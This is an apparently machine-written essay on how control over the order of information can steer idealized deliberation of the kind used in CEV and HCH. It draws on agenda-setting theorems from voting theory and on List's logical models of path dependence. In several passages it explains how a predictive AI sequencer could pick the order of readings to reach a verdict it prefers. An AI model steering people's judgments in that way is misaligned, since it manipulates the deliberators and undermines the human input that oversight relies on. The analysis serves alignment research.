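# Steering idealized deliberation by controlling the order of information

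## What it means to set the order of an idealized deliberation

Idealized deliberation is reflection with more time, knowledge or help than real life offers. Some moral philosophers define what is good for a person by the verdict of such reflection. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, have proposed that a very capable AI should act on that verdict. But nobody can think about everything at once, so someone or something has to decide what the deliberator considers first, next and last.

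Suppose a person spends a simulated year considering whether humans may raise animals for food. An AI assistant holds 365 readings, including studies of animal minds, philosophical essays, and memoirs by farmers and slaughterhouse workers. Nothing in them is false. The person will read one a day and give a verdict after finishing them all. The assistant chooses only the order, and there are more than 10^778 possible orders. If the early readings affect how the person interprets the later ones, two of those orders could lead the same person to opposite verdicts, even though the assistant would not have lied or withheld any of the readings in either case.

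The assistant in this case is a *sequencer*, the person, rule or AI system that decides what a deliberator considers next. The *endpoint* is the verdict at which a deliberation stops. A deliberation has *path dependence* if considering the same material in a different order leads to a different endpoint. In symbols, let V(π) be the endpoint the person reaches by taking the readings in order π. The deliberation is path-dependent if V(π) ≠ V(π′) for at least two orders π and π′. Steering also requires that the sequencer have a verdict in mind and pick a π that produces it.

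Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If a waiter offers this customer two toppings, and then offers the third as an alternative to the one chosen, the customer always ends up with the topping offered last. A customer who first chooses between onions and pineapple picks onions, then switches to mushrooms. A customer who first chooses between pineapple and mushrooms picks pineapple, then switches to onions. A waiter who knows these preferences can therefore sell any of the three toppings by setting the order, even though the customer makes every choice freely.

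### Three proposals that treat the endpoint as a standard

Ideal-adviser theories hold that what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would advise. Peter Railton gave a well-known version in his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of the laws of nature and of A's own psychology, history and circumstances. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if he were in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. This is meant to avoid the "conditional fallacy", a mistake that arises when idealizing a person removes the thing at issue. For example, A+ has no use for a library card because he already knows everything, but A may have good reason to get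 one. Philosophers still dispute the account. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) questions whether Railton can both ground a person's good in natural facts and show why it should have a claim on that person. Railton's definition describes the adviser after the learning is over and does not specify the order in which A took in the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends a similar idea from one person to humanity. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had matured further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should first set out to implement it. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, lists ideal-adviser theories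 among the closest predecessors of the moral theory behind CEV.

In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. Fred is missing only one fact, so a sequencer has nothing to put in order. In a harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky remarks that versions of him living through parallel histories "would probably write different AIs". Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability *spread*, and he wants the AI to leave options open where spread is large. On the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, he likewise says that the AI should not itself choose between several "attractors",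 meaning stable places where the extrapolation could settle.

HCH comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). The letters stand for "humans consulting HCH", and the definition is also circular. A human, Hugh, answers questions with the help of a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who may consult further copies. Christiano says this is the best precise specification he has of a human's "enlightened judgment", though he grants that it has plenty of problems.

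Christiano's essay *Implementing our considered judgment* develops a closely related idea mathematically. Let J be any device that answers questions, and let R[J] be the improved device that results when Christiano spends a few days on each question while consulting J. If J = R[J], further reflection changes nothing, so he has reached a reflective equilibrium, and J's answers are by definition his considered judgments. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may randomize its answers, but it does not guarantee that there is only one. Christiano describes a bad candidate, a "virus" answer that causes whoever reads it to give the same answer to whatever they were working on. A commenter on the HCH post likewise suspects that the process has many fixed points, some of them weird. Christiano also holds himself and his environment constant, so that the same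 few days unfold each time with only the question and the device changed. The environment he holds constant includes whatever determines which paper is on the desk on the first morning.

In each of these proposals, the endpoint of deliberation serves as the standard for the right answer, whereas the result of an ordinary inquiry can be checked against something else. Arbital compares agreement on CEV to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on the experimental method. The comparison explains why people with different values might accept a common procedure, but it works less well for order. If reading the evidence in a bad sequence misled one of the scientists, the electron would still have its mass, and a later experiment could expose the error. Yudkowsky, by contrast, takes the reply he would give under the improved conditions and proposes to "call it the right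 answer". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that, on this general view, the endpoint of the inquiry constitutes the truth that the inquiry seeks, and he suspects that this is not inquiry of the normal kind. One may treat HCH's answers as merely better than one's own, but a machine that acts on them still has no second source to check them against. Some people expect the problem to disappear because good reflection leads to the same place from any starting point; a comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* defends the hope of a "path-independent attractor-well". None of the three definitions settles whether that hope is reasonable.

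### Order and three neighbouring powers

A sequencer often has other powers too, such as choosing which items the deliberator sees, how they are worded, or when the deliberation stops. The effects of these powers are easy to mistake for effects of order. In the year-long case, all of these are settled in advance, so the sequencer controls only the order.

Most existing safeguards concern which items are included. The Alignment Forum's account of extrapolated volition separates valid arguments from arguments that merely change people's minds, and gives a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain as an example of what to exclude. A filter like that would stop the pixels but pass each of the 365 readings, so it would also pass them in any order unless it applied to sequences too. Defenders of CEV could reply that Yudkowsky's definition requires the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in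 the way they would wish, and people might well have wishes about order. But finding out what those wishes were would also require asking questions in some order.

Wording can matter even when the content stays the same. For the customer with circular tastes, Arbital suggests, among other options, working out what they would ask for after learning about preference reversals and their own case. Arbital adds that the answer might vary wildly with how someone explains the concept, and if so recommends falling back on something simpler, such as letting the customer choose among all three toppings at once.

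Control over the order of information combines most readily with control over when deliberation stops. Suppose there are ten readings of equal weight, five on each side. A person who keeps a plain tally and reads all ten ends level, whatever the order. But if the same person stops as soon as one side leads by three, a sequencer can decide the outcome by putting three readings from that side first. Limited time has a similar effect. Christiano allows a few days per question and concedes that his judgment would not be reasonable if he had only seconds. If the person in the simulated year tires after 100 days, whoever ordered the 365 readings has also chosen which 265 the person never sees. Order can therefore strongly affect the outcome of a deliberation even if the deliberator gives each reading the same weight wherever it appears.

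### What a sequencer needs in order to steer

A sequencer can control the verdict through order only if the verdict varies with the order, the sequencer can predict better than chance how it varies, and the sequencer can get the deliberator to follow the chosen order.

Controlling the order of information cannot steer deliberation on some questions, because every order leads to the same answer. Christiano considers whether White can win a game of chess. He would take each of White's possible moves in turn and consult his considered judgment on the resulting position. If any move wins, White wins. The order doesn't matter as long as he covers every move and judges each correctly. A moral question might have this structure, but we can't tell that from the definition of idealized deliberation.

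Someone can use the order of information to steer a deliberation only if they can predict its effects. Yudkowsky accepts that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change the destiny of the species. He jokes that he will roll thirteen dice to set the AI program's random seeds, and that one of them might make somebody ruler of Australia. Nobody could use the dice to get that result, because nobody knows which roll would produce it. A human assistant choosing the order of 365 readings may be similarly unable to predict the effects. An AI assistant may be able to, because the proposals themselves call for predictive models. CEV needs a detailed model of how Fred responds to what he learns in order to compute what he would want, and Christiano's procedure relies on a predictor that supplies his answer 99 times in 100 without consulting him. If such a system also controls the order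 of information, it has the knowledge it needs to steer the deliberation, and can choose among outcomes that look random to the deliberator.

Control over the order can also fail. A real person can skip ahead, go to a library, or ask a friend what to read next, but someone inside a simulation can do these things only if its designers made them possible. In HCH, Hugh writes his own questions, so it is much less clear who sets the order.

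Different bodies of evidence bear on different conditions, so a strong result on one condition does not make up for a missing result on another. Theorems about voting agendas and logical models of a single reasoner concern whether the endpoint can vary at all, and they often assume that the sequencer has full knowledge and the deliberator obeys. Probabilistic models identify ways of revising beliefs in which order makes no difference. Experiments on individuals and groups measure how much order changes the outcome for real people, who are not idealized. Studies of AI systems bear more on prediction (whether a machine can foresee a person's response) and control (whether people take the path it lays out).

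### Harmless and troubling dependence on order

Some effects of order are not worrying. A mathematics textbook teaches addition before multiplication, and a pupil who read the chapters in reverse would struggle and learn more slowly. But that pupil would still reach the same conclusions as one who read them in order, such as that seven times eight is fifty-six, and either could check by counting. A pupil who reached a wrong answer could discover the mistake, and would then want the better order.

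Prerequisites of this kind still leave much of the sequence for the sequencer to decide. Suppose the 365 readings fall into 73 short courses of five readings each, and the assistant must keep each course in its proper order but may interleave the courses freely. More than 10^626 sequences remain. An introduction to neuroscience should come before a paper on pain in fish, but the farmer's memoir could come before or after both without violating any prerequisite.

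Dependence on order becomes troubling when the two readers finish the same material, disagree, and cannot find a mistake in either path. Each verdict is stable, and each reader believes the order they followed helped them see clearly. More reading cannot settle the disagreement, since both have read everything, and if the endpoint of deliberation is the standard, there is nothing else to consult. Yudkowsky considers a similar case one level up, where different starting definitions of volition settle into different self-consistent final ones, and he is relaxed about it as long as the outcome is a good place to live. That seems fair when the differences arise by accident. But he also wants the programmers to have no larger a vote than anyone else, and whoever sets the order would have a larger vote if they could choose among several acceptable endpoints.

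## Voting theorems on the power of the agenda setter

A more careful person than the pizza customer might not have circular preferences for a waiter to exploit, but a group can have them even when each of its members is consistent. Since the 1970s, political scientists have worked out how much power this gives to an *agenda setter*, whoever decides which options a group votes on and in what order. Their theorems concern votes rather than information, but they give exact conditions under which controlling the order amounts to controlling the result.

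### A cycle among three voters

Priya, Quinn and Rosa must choose one of three options. Priya ranks them A > B > C, Quinn B > C > A, and Rosa C > A > B. They vote on two options at a time, and the winner faces the remaining option. Priya and Rosa prefer A to B, Priya and Quinn prefer B to C, and Quinn and Rosa prefer C to A. There is therefore no *Condorcet winner*, an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

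As with the pizza toppings, the option introduced last always wins. If the agenda setter starts with A against B, for example, A wins and then loses to C. She can therefore get any of the three results without hiding an option or changing anybody's mind.

So far the three have voted *sincerely*, each choosing whichever of the two options they like better. *Sophisticated* voters look ahead. When the agenda starts with A against B and brings in C at the end, everyone can see that A would lose to C in the final vote and B would beat C, so an early vote for A is in effect a vote for C. Priya likes C least, so she votes for B even though she prefers A. Quinn also votes for B, and Rosa votes for A in the hope of getting C. B wins two to one and then beats C, which would have won under sincere voting.

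The agenda setter can adapt to this. When the voters look ahead, the winner is the option that can beat whichever one comes last:

| Option introduced last | Winner if everyone votes sincerely | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | C |
| B | B | A |
| C | C | B |

An agenda setter who wants C to win should put C last if the voters are sincere and A last if they are sophisticated. She needs to know which kind of voters she has, but with either kind, each of the three agendas produces a different winner.

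The economist Charles Plott named the property missing here *path independence* and set out axioms for it in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice* (1973). It requires that choosing from a large set give the same result as dividing the set into parts, choosing from each part, and then choosing among the winners. If f(S) is what the group chooses from a set S, the condition is f(S ∪ T) = f(f(S) ∪ f(T)). Majority voting violates this condition in the example because setting C aside until the end gives C, setting A aside until the end gives A, and no single choice from the full set could match both.

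### How a chain of votes can reach almost any result

With three options, the agenda setter can choose among at most three results. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows that she can do far more when there are many options that differ in several ways. In its model, each option is a point in a space with one dimension per issue, so a budget might be a point whose coordinates are spending on schools and spending on roads. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. If there are at least two dimensions, everyone votes sincerely, and every point loses to some other point, then a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

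Norman Schofield proved another version in 1978, for preferences that vary smoothly over the space. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended his own result to a wide class of preferences, so that distance no longer has to matter in the same way to everybody. A chain links almost any two points if small changes in an option cause only small changes in how much people like it, and no two people have the same preferences within any small region.

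An agenda setter can use a series of majority votes to move a decision far from what any voter wants. For example, three households at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 km from its centre, plan to dig a shared well. Each household wants the well as near as possible, and the current plan puts it at the centre. The agenda setter picks two households and draws a straight line through their houses. She proposes the mirror image of the current site on the other side of that line, moved a few metres back towards the line. The new site is slightly nearer to both households, so it wins by two votes to one, however far it is from the third. If she repeats this with each pair in turn, the site moves to about 2, 3.5, 5.3, 6.9, 8.7 and 10.4 km from the centre over six votes.

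Once the site is 10.4 km from the centre, a majority prefers any site within about 8 km of the centre. If the agenda setter lives 7 km from the centre, in any direction, she can propose her own garden as the seventh option and win. Each household then has to walk at least 5 km for water, although the original plan would have put the well 2 km from every door. McKelvey pointed out in 1979 that agendas can lead to options that everyone likes less than some alternative.

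### Limits on the agenda setter

The order of votes stops mattering when the options lie along a single line. Suppose a legislature is setting one tax rate, and each member likes a rate less the further it is from their ideal. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. By the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black published in 1948, the median member's ideal rate beats every other rate. The median member and everyone whose ideal is lower would vote for it against a higher rate, and the median member and everyone whose ideal is higher would vote for it against a lower rate. It therefore wins wherever it comes on the agenda, although an agenda setter might still keep it off the agenda.

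This protection disappears when options vary along two or more dimensions. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, points out that a Condorcet winner then almost never exists, even with single-peaked preferences. Where one does exist, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can remove it. With more dimensions, there are more ways for some majority to trade a loss on one issue for a gain on another.

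Even without a Condorcet winner, getting to an extreme result can take an unreasonable amount of work. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, measured this difficulty with a circle called the *yolk*. A median line is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. If its radius is r, each sincere vote can move the result away from the centre by at most 2r. In the well example r is 1 km, so six votes were enough to go that far. If r were 50 metres, reaching a garden 7 km from the centre would take at least 70 votes, and the proposals would have to swing wildly from side to side. Moving towards the centre is much easier, since an agenda setter can reach any more central point in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk.

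The agenda setter also has to know everyone's preferences, and voters have to care about very small differences. The households must be willing to move a well several kilometres because the new site is a few metres closer to two of them. Rules of procedure can limit her further. In parliaments that follow Anglo-American practice, the status quo is normally voted on last. Under this rule, the households' final vote would be between the garden and the original site, and all three would reject the garden.

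Voters who look ahead impose a different limit on the agenda setter, which political scientists describe with the idea of covering. One option *covers* another if it beats the other and everything the other beats. The *uncovered set*, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980, contains the options that no other option covers. Each of them beats every other option either directly or through one intermediate option. In the cycle with Priya, Quinn and Rosa, all three options are uncovered, which fits with the agenda setter being able to get any of them.

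In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast examined what happens when everybody acts strategically, and concluded that the rules for constructing an agenda constrain what majorities choose. In the version published in 1984, they showed that if the agenda setter must announce the whole agenda in advance and the voters look ahead, she cannot get any option that the status quo covers. For the households, this means the well would end up no more than 4 km from the centre.

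Not every uncovered option can win in this way. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which options can win under some agenda when voters look ahead. These options are now called the Banks set. An option is in the set if it tops a list in which every option beats all those below it, and no option outside the list beats everything on it.

How much these limits matter depends on the number of voters and how their ideal points lie. Feld, Grofman and colleagues (1987), in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, found that the Banks set and the uncovered set are the same for three voters, and that both fill the whole triangle when the voters' ideal points form an equilateral one. Foresight would therefore save the households from the garden 7 km away but leave the agenda setter free to put the well almost anywhere between their houses. The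 yolk tends to shrink as a group grows, and the uncovered set tends to shrink with it. The arrangement of ideal points can also matter a great deal when the number of voters stays the same. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, describe two five-person committees that differ only in one member's ideal point. The uncovered set takes up about 64 per cent of the *Pareto set* (the options for which no alternative is better for everybody) in one committee and 18 per cent in the other.

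There is some evidence that real groups end up in this central region. Bianco and colleagues reexamined committee experiments that Morris Fiorina and Plott ran in the 1970s, and found that 12 of 15 committees in one series chose outcomes in the uncovered set and another came very close. These results count against the idea that majority rule produces outcomes scattered across the whole range of options when there is no Condorcet winner. They are weaker evidence about whether a single agenda setter could steer a group to a particular outcome.

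### Agenda setters who choose proposals as they go

The uncovered set limits an agenda setter who has to fix the agenda in advance. But a committee chair can often see the result of one vote before choosing the next proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies this case, with voters who look ahead and an agenda setter who cannot make binding promises about later proposals.

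Their example has four policies, and the agenda setter ranks them w > x > y > z. The three voters rank them z > w > x > y, x > y > z > w, and y > z > w > x. The current policy is z, which every voter prefers to w. But majorities prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. If the voters are sincere, the agenda setter can propose y, then x, then w, and get her favourite. If they look ahead and she has to fix the agenda in advance, the best she can get is x, because z covers w.

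Now suppose she has three rounds and can choose each proposal as she goes. She again proposes y, x and w, and all three pass, even though the voters foresee everything. Working backwards shows why. In the last round, she will propose her favorite of the policies that would pass, replacing z with y, y with x, or x with w. So if two rounds remain, a group that still has z will end up with x, and a group that has moved to y will end up with w. The opening vote on whether to replace z with y is therefore a choice between ending at w and ending at x, and two of the three voters prefer w. The same two voters support each later proposal for the same reason. All three voters would have preferred to keep z, but rejecting y would not keep it, because the agenda setter would still have two rounds left.

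Ali and colleagues call a situation *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the agenda setter's favourite, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Suppose there are finitely many policies, no one's ranking has ties, and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. They prove that she then gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the situation is manipulable. For instance, if a majority preferred her second choice to her favourite, she could not move from her second choice, because the only policy she likes better would not pass. In spatial models with three or more dimensions, almost every situation is manipulable. If she can also offer side payments, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule.

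This result requires a deadline. Ali and colleagues compare it with earlier models in which voters can reconsider forever and the agenda setter has much less power. They conclude that an agenda setter without a natural deadline benefits from inventing an excuse for one.

### Whether real groups have cycles

The political scientist William Riker thought that these theorems undermined the common idea that democratic votes reveal "the will of the people." He argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that talk of such a will is often empty, because voters may not have one collectively. In the 1980s he coined the word *heresthetic* for the art of winning by restructuring a decision instead of persuading anyone. Its methods include controlling the agenda, voting strategically, and introducing a new issue that splits the opposing side.

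Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles rarely arise in real politics. He also argued that experiments had falsified the theorems' predictions, since laboratory committees tend to settle on a stable result. Ingham thinks this confuses cyclic preferences with cycling from one result to another. Priya, Quinn and Rosa have cyclic preferences even if they vote twice, accept the result and go home. The experimenters had given their committees preferences with no Condorcet winner, so a stable result could not show that cyclic preferences were absent. Ingham adds that the statistical studies which found no clear evidence of cycles looked at a limited number of options, such as candidates in an election. The theorems about spaces of options apply to problems like dividing a budget, where the possibilities are practically endless.

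Ingham argues that nobody has good evidence that cycles are rare, and that theory gives a reason to expect them in decisions about budgets or combinations of taxes, though he does not claim to have shown that they are common. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us how often an agenda setter could benefit from a cycle, given the limits above. The frequency of cycles in ordinary politics may also be a poor guide to how often they would occur when somebody wants one. As Ali and colleagues note, an agenda setter can bundle a decision in one or two dimensions with other issues, even settled ones, until the package becomes manipulable.

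### From votes to the order of information

To apply these results to a single deliberator, we can treat the person's competing values as the voters. Suppose the person in the simulated year is considering three policies on raising animals for food: a ban (A), strict welfare rules with subsidies for farmers (B), and no change (C). For the animals, the best order is A > B > C. For farmers' livelihoods, it is B > C > A. The person also wants laws to be simple, which favors C > A > B, because having no law is simplest and detailed welfare rules are the most complicated. If the person compares two policies at a time and picks the one that more of these values favor, the result is the same cycle as before, so whoever decides which comparison comes first can choose the verdict.

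A person can avoid being steered by order if they weigh how much is at stake on each count. If A, B and C score 10, 7 and 0 for the animals, 0, 6 and 5 for livelihoods, and 2, 0 and 3 for simplicity, the totals are 12, 13 and 8, so B wins in any order. But this requires putting animals, livelihoods and simplicity on one scale, and some people doubt that this is possible. *Individual Choice when Objects have "Ordinal" Properties* (Plott and co-authors, 1975) proves that if a person can only rank options on each count, and their choices never form a cycle, then a single characteristic must determine the choice. Someone who will neither weigh their values nor let one override the rest may therefore be open to steering by order. If the values behave like voters in a spatial model, having only a few of them increases this risk, because the yolk tends to be large when there are few voters.

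A single person also has some advantages over a committee. The voters in the example by Ali and colleagues cannot keep z because none of them can bind the others to reject every proposal, but one person who notices that z is better than w in every respect can keep it. A person can also consider all three options together, or return to one they have already rejected. Returning might restart the cycle, and the verdict would then depend on when the person stopped.

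A larger gap is that the theorems hold preferences fixed and change only the order of the votes, whereas the 365 readings are supposed to change what the person thinks. In Riker's terms, an agenda setter practises heresthetic (structuring the choice in order to win), while someone who chooses what a person reads next is also close to practising rhetoric (persuasion). The voting results apply most directly if the person reaches conclusions as they read and does not reopen them, for example by ruling out a ban in March and comparing the remaining policies in June. The order of the readings could then set the order of the comparisons. Christian List has modelled a related case, in which a person's earlier judgments constrain later ones. If the person waits until the end to compare all the policies at once, the theorems give no reason to think that the order of the readings matters.

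But the theorems give no reassurance either. Suppose the only question is how much meat people should eat, and the person has a single ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. If that ideal is on the agenda, no order of votes could lead the person away from it. Reading a slaughterhouse worker's memoir early on could still change how the person reads everything after it, and so change the ideal itself.

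## Logical models of one mind considering propositions in sequence

People usually think through a hard question one point at a time, relying on their earlier conclusions when they consider later points. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, the philosopher Christian List (2002) worked out when the order of the points determines the answer. He published a later version in the *American Political Science Review* in 2004. List begins with the puzzle that two arguments can each start from premises a person is inclined to accept, use only valid steps, and reach opposite conclusions.

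### A verdict on national service

In List's model, a person has an *initial disposition* on each proposition in a set, which is the judgment they would make if they considered it alone. They consider the propositions one at a time, in an order called a *decision path*. If the propositions they have already accepted imply the new one or its negation, they accept whichever is implied, even if this goes against their initial disposition. Otherwise they follow their initial disposition. List calls this rule *priority to the past*, and someone who follows it never accepts a contradiction.

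His example concerns compulsory national service. Suppose a person would accept each of these five propositions if it came up alone:

- P: Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- Q: National service reduces crime by young people.
- R: National service is justifiable.
- If P, then not R.
- If Q, then R.

List takes this person through the propositions in two different orders.

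| Step | First order | Judgment | Second order | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Accept | Q | Accept |
| 2 | If P, then not R | Accept | If Q, then R | Accept |
| 3 | R | Reject | R | Accept |
| 4 | Q | Accept | If P, then not R | Accept |
| 5 | If Q, then R | Reject | P | Reject |

In the first order, the person concludes that national service is unjustifiable and that reducing crime would not justify it. In the second, the person concludes that national service is justifiable and that young people should not be free to decide their own plans. The person has the same dispositions both times and makes no logical mistakes.

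The person ends up approving of national service in 92 of the 120 possible orders and rejecting it in the other 28. Approval is more common partly because R is one of the things the person is disposed to accept. If R always comes last, 12 orders lead to each verdict. In those orders, the person accepts the first three premises they meet and has to reject the fourth. A sequencer who wants them to approve of national service can therefore put P, or "if P, then not R", in fourth place.

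### Why a hidden inconsistency is enough

List proves exactly when a person's verdict on a proposition can go either way. Let D be the set of propositions that the person is initially disposed to accept, and let V(π) be the set they have accepted by the end of decision path π. For any proposition φ under consideration, there are two paths π₁ and π₂ with

φ ∈ V(π₁) and ¬φ ∈ V(π₂)

if and only if D has two subsets S₁ and S₂, each consistent on its own, such that S₁ entails φ and S₂ entails ¬φ. In other words, some pair of paths leads to opposite verdicts on a proposition exactly when the person's initial dispositions are jointly inconsistent with respect to it. For national service, S₁ contains Q and "if Q, then R", and S₂ contains P and "if P, then not R".

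A sequencer can also use the proof to choose an order. To get φ, the sequencer can present the members of S₁ first. They don't conflict with each other, so the person accepts them all and must then accept φ whenever it comes up. Starting with S₂ instead leads to ¬φ. Conversely, opposite verdicts must come from two sets like S₁ and S₂, because anything a person accepts under this rule is either something they were disposed to accept or a consequence of such things. Whoever chose the first two propositions in the national service case could settle the verdict, because no later proposition could undo it. If the 365 readings worked the same way, a sequencer might need to control only the first few days.

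The inconsistency has to bear on the question. A sequencer can't use someone's conflicting views about taxation to control their verdict on eating meat unless other beliefs connect the two subjects. The pizza customer's inconsistency is relevant because their three rankings cannot all be true if "better than" is transitive.

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, call an inconsistency in a person's dispositions *explicit* if the person would accept both a proposition and its negation, and *implicit* if the conflict lies in what the dispositions entail. Implicit inconsistencies often involve a failure of *deductive closure*, the requirement that a person be disposed to accept whatever follows from the other propositions they are disposed to accept. The person in List's example is disposed to accept P and "if P, then not R", but not the conclusion that national service is unjustifiable.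 If, for every proposition, someone is disposed to accept either it or its negation but not both, then the order in which they consider propositions can reverse their verdict on φ if and only if their dispositions fail deductive closure with respect to φ or ¬φ.

Such a conflict can be hard to find. Leaving R aside, any three of the four premises about freedom and crime are consistent, so the person will find nothing wrong until they examine all four together. If each of the 365 readings supported one proposition, there would be 66,430 pairs to compare and about 727 million groups of four. Some conflicts could involve even more propositions. As Gold and List point out, finding every implicit inconsistency would mean working out all the implications of everything one is disposed to accept.

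The sequencer also has to work to find an inconsistency. List says that an agenda setter can choose the path that brings about a preferred outcome only "given sufficient information and computational power". The sequencer has to know what the person would think of each proposition on its own and find two sets of premises that support opposite conclusions. One such pair is enough for the sequencer, but a person who wants to be safe has to rule out every such pair. An AI system that found one could also warn the person about it.

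A weaker form of path dependence can occur even if the person's dispositions are consistent. Suppose someone is disposed to accept P and "if P, then not R", but has no disposition either way on R. They will leave R undecided if they consider it first, but reject it if they consider it last. List shows that consistent dispositions can produce this kind of difference whenever they are not deductively closed, although they can never produce opposite verdicts. Even so, a machine that acts on a verdict and does nothing without one would behave differently in the two cases.

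Like the voting theorems, the model holds a person's initial dispositions fixed, so it leaves out how reading can change their mind. It also treats acceptance as all or nothing. List thinks this is more realistic for propositions about what should be done than for factual ones, where degrees of belief may matter.

### How consistent values can produce an inconsistent person

List's results about groups suggest that a person could have dispositions like these without being careless. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three members of a government decide whether to spend more on education, health and defence, and whether to raise taxes. The first member wants more for education and health, the second for education and defence, and the third for health and defence. None of them wants higher taxes, and all agree that the government can't increase all three kinds of spending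 without raising taxes. They decide each question by majority vote unless their earlier decisions already settle it.

If the members begin with taxes, they unanimously reject an increase. They then approve more spending on education and health, but have to refuse more for defence even though two of them want it. If they leave taxes until last, they approve all three kinds of spending and have to raise taxes, which they all oppose. The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's own views are consistent.

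Replacing majority voting with another rule would not solve the problem in general. List considers rules that take the yes and no judgments on each proposition and turn them into a group judgment, in the same way for every proposition. He proves that no such rule can do all of the following:

- allow the members any complete and consistent combination of views
- give every member equal weight
- always reach a verdict on every proposition
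- reach the same verdicts whatever the order.

In the proof for three people, one accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. Two people therefore accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true, so a rule that gives everyone equal weight has to treat these three propositions alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, a complete set of verdicts must include "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction. Either way, the group's initial dispositions are inconsistent, and considering the propositions in different orders can lead it to opposite verdicts.

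The same could happen within one person if we again treat their values as the voters. Each value might support a consistent set of judgments, but if the person is disposed to accept whatever most of their values support, their dispositions may be inconsistent in the same way as the government's. Applying each value more thoroughly would not help, because the inconsistency comes from how the person combines the values.

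List describes several escape routes for groups, which also have counterparts within a person. If the group accepts a proposition only when everyone agrees, order makes no difference, but the group has no verdict on anything its members dispute. A *supermajority* rule requires less than unanimity. If there are m pairs of propositions and their negations, none equivalent to another pair, then requiring support from more than (m − 1)/m of the members rules out opposite verdicts, but the group could still reach a verdict in one order and none in another. The threshold rises quickly with m. For the government, which has four decisions and the link between them to consider, it is 80 per cent, so all three members would have to agree. For 365 independent propositions, it would be about 99.7 per cent.

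A group can also let one consistent member decide everything, which List calls dictatorship. The equivalent in a person is letting a single value override the rest.

His third escape route depends on the views people hold. A group has *unidimensional alignment* if its members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. For example, they might stand in order from most liberal to most conservative. If the group has an odd number of members, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on everything. That person has consistent views, so the order of propositions makes no difference. The government members cannot form such a line, because each is alone in opposing one kind of spending and would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends. A person's values might line up like this on some questions, though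 there seems to be no general reason to expect it.

In a group, path dependence can cause trouble even if everyone agrees to a fixed order. Suppose the government begins with taxes and then considers education, health and defence. The third member cares most about defence. By voting against the extra health spending that she in fact wants, she can keep the money free for defence, which then passes. List proves that under majority voting no single member can gain by misreporting their views when every order would lead to the same verdicts. (He assumes that people never prefer an outcome that is further from their own views on every proposition.)

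### Framing effects as differences in order

These results show that order could matter to someone with inconsistent dispositions. To steer such a person, a sequencer must also be able to put them on the path that leads to the verdict the sequencer wants. Gold and List separate these two requirements in their account of *framing effects*, in which people make different choices depending on how someone presents the same problem. Their logical condition is that two decision paths lead to opposite verdicts on a proposition. Their empirical condition is that two ways of presenting the problem lead the person to follow those paths.

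They apply this to an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent of them chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

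Gold and List suggest that many people are disposed to accept two principles. One, which favours the certain option, is that it is not worth risking that nobody will be saved if another programme is certain to save some people. The other, which favours the gamble, is that it is unacceptable to consign some people to certain death if another programme offers a chance that nobody will die. On this account, people consider the first principle early when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the second when they are described in terms of deaths, and they stop deliberating once they reach a verdict.

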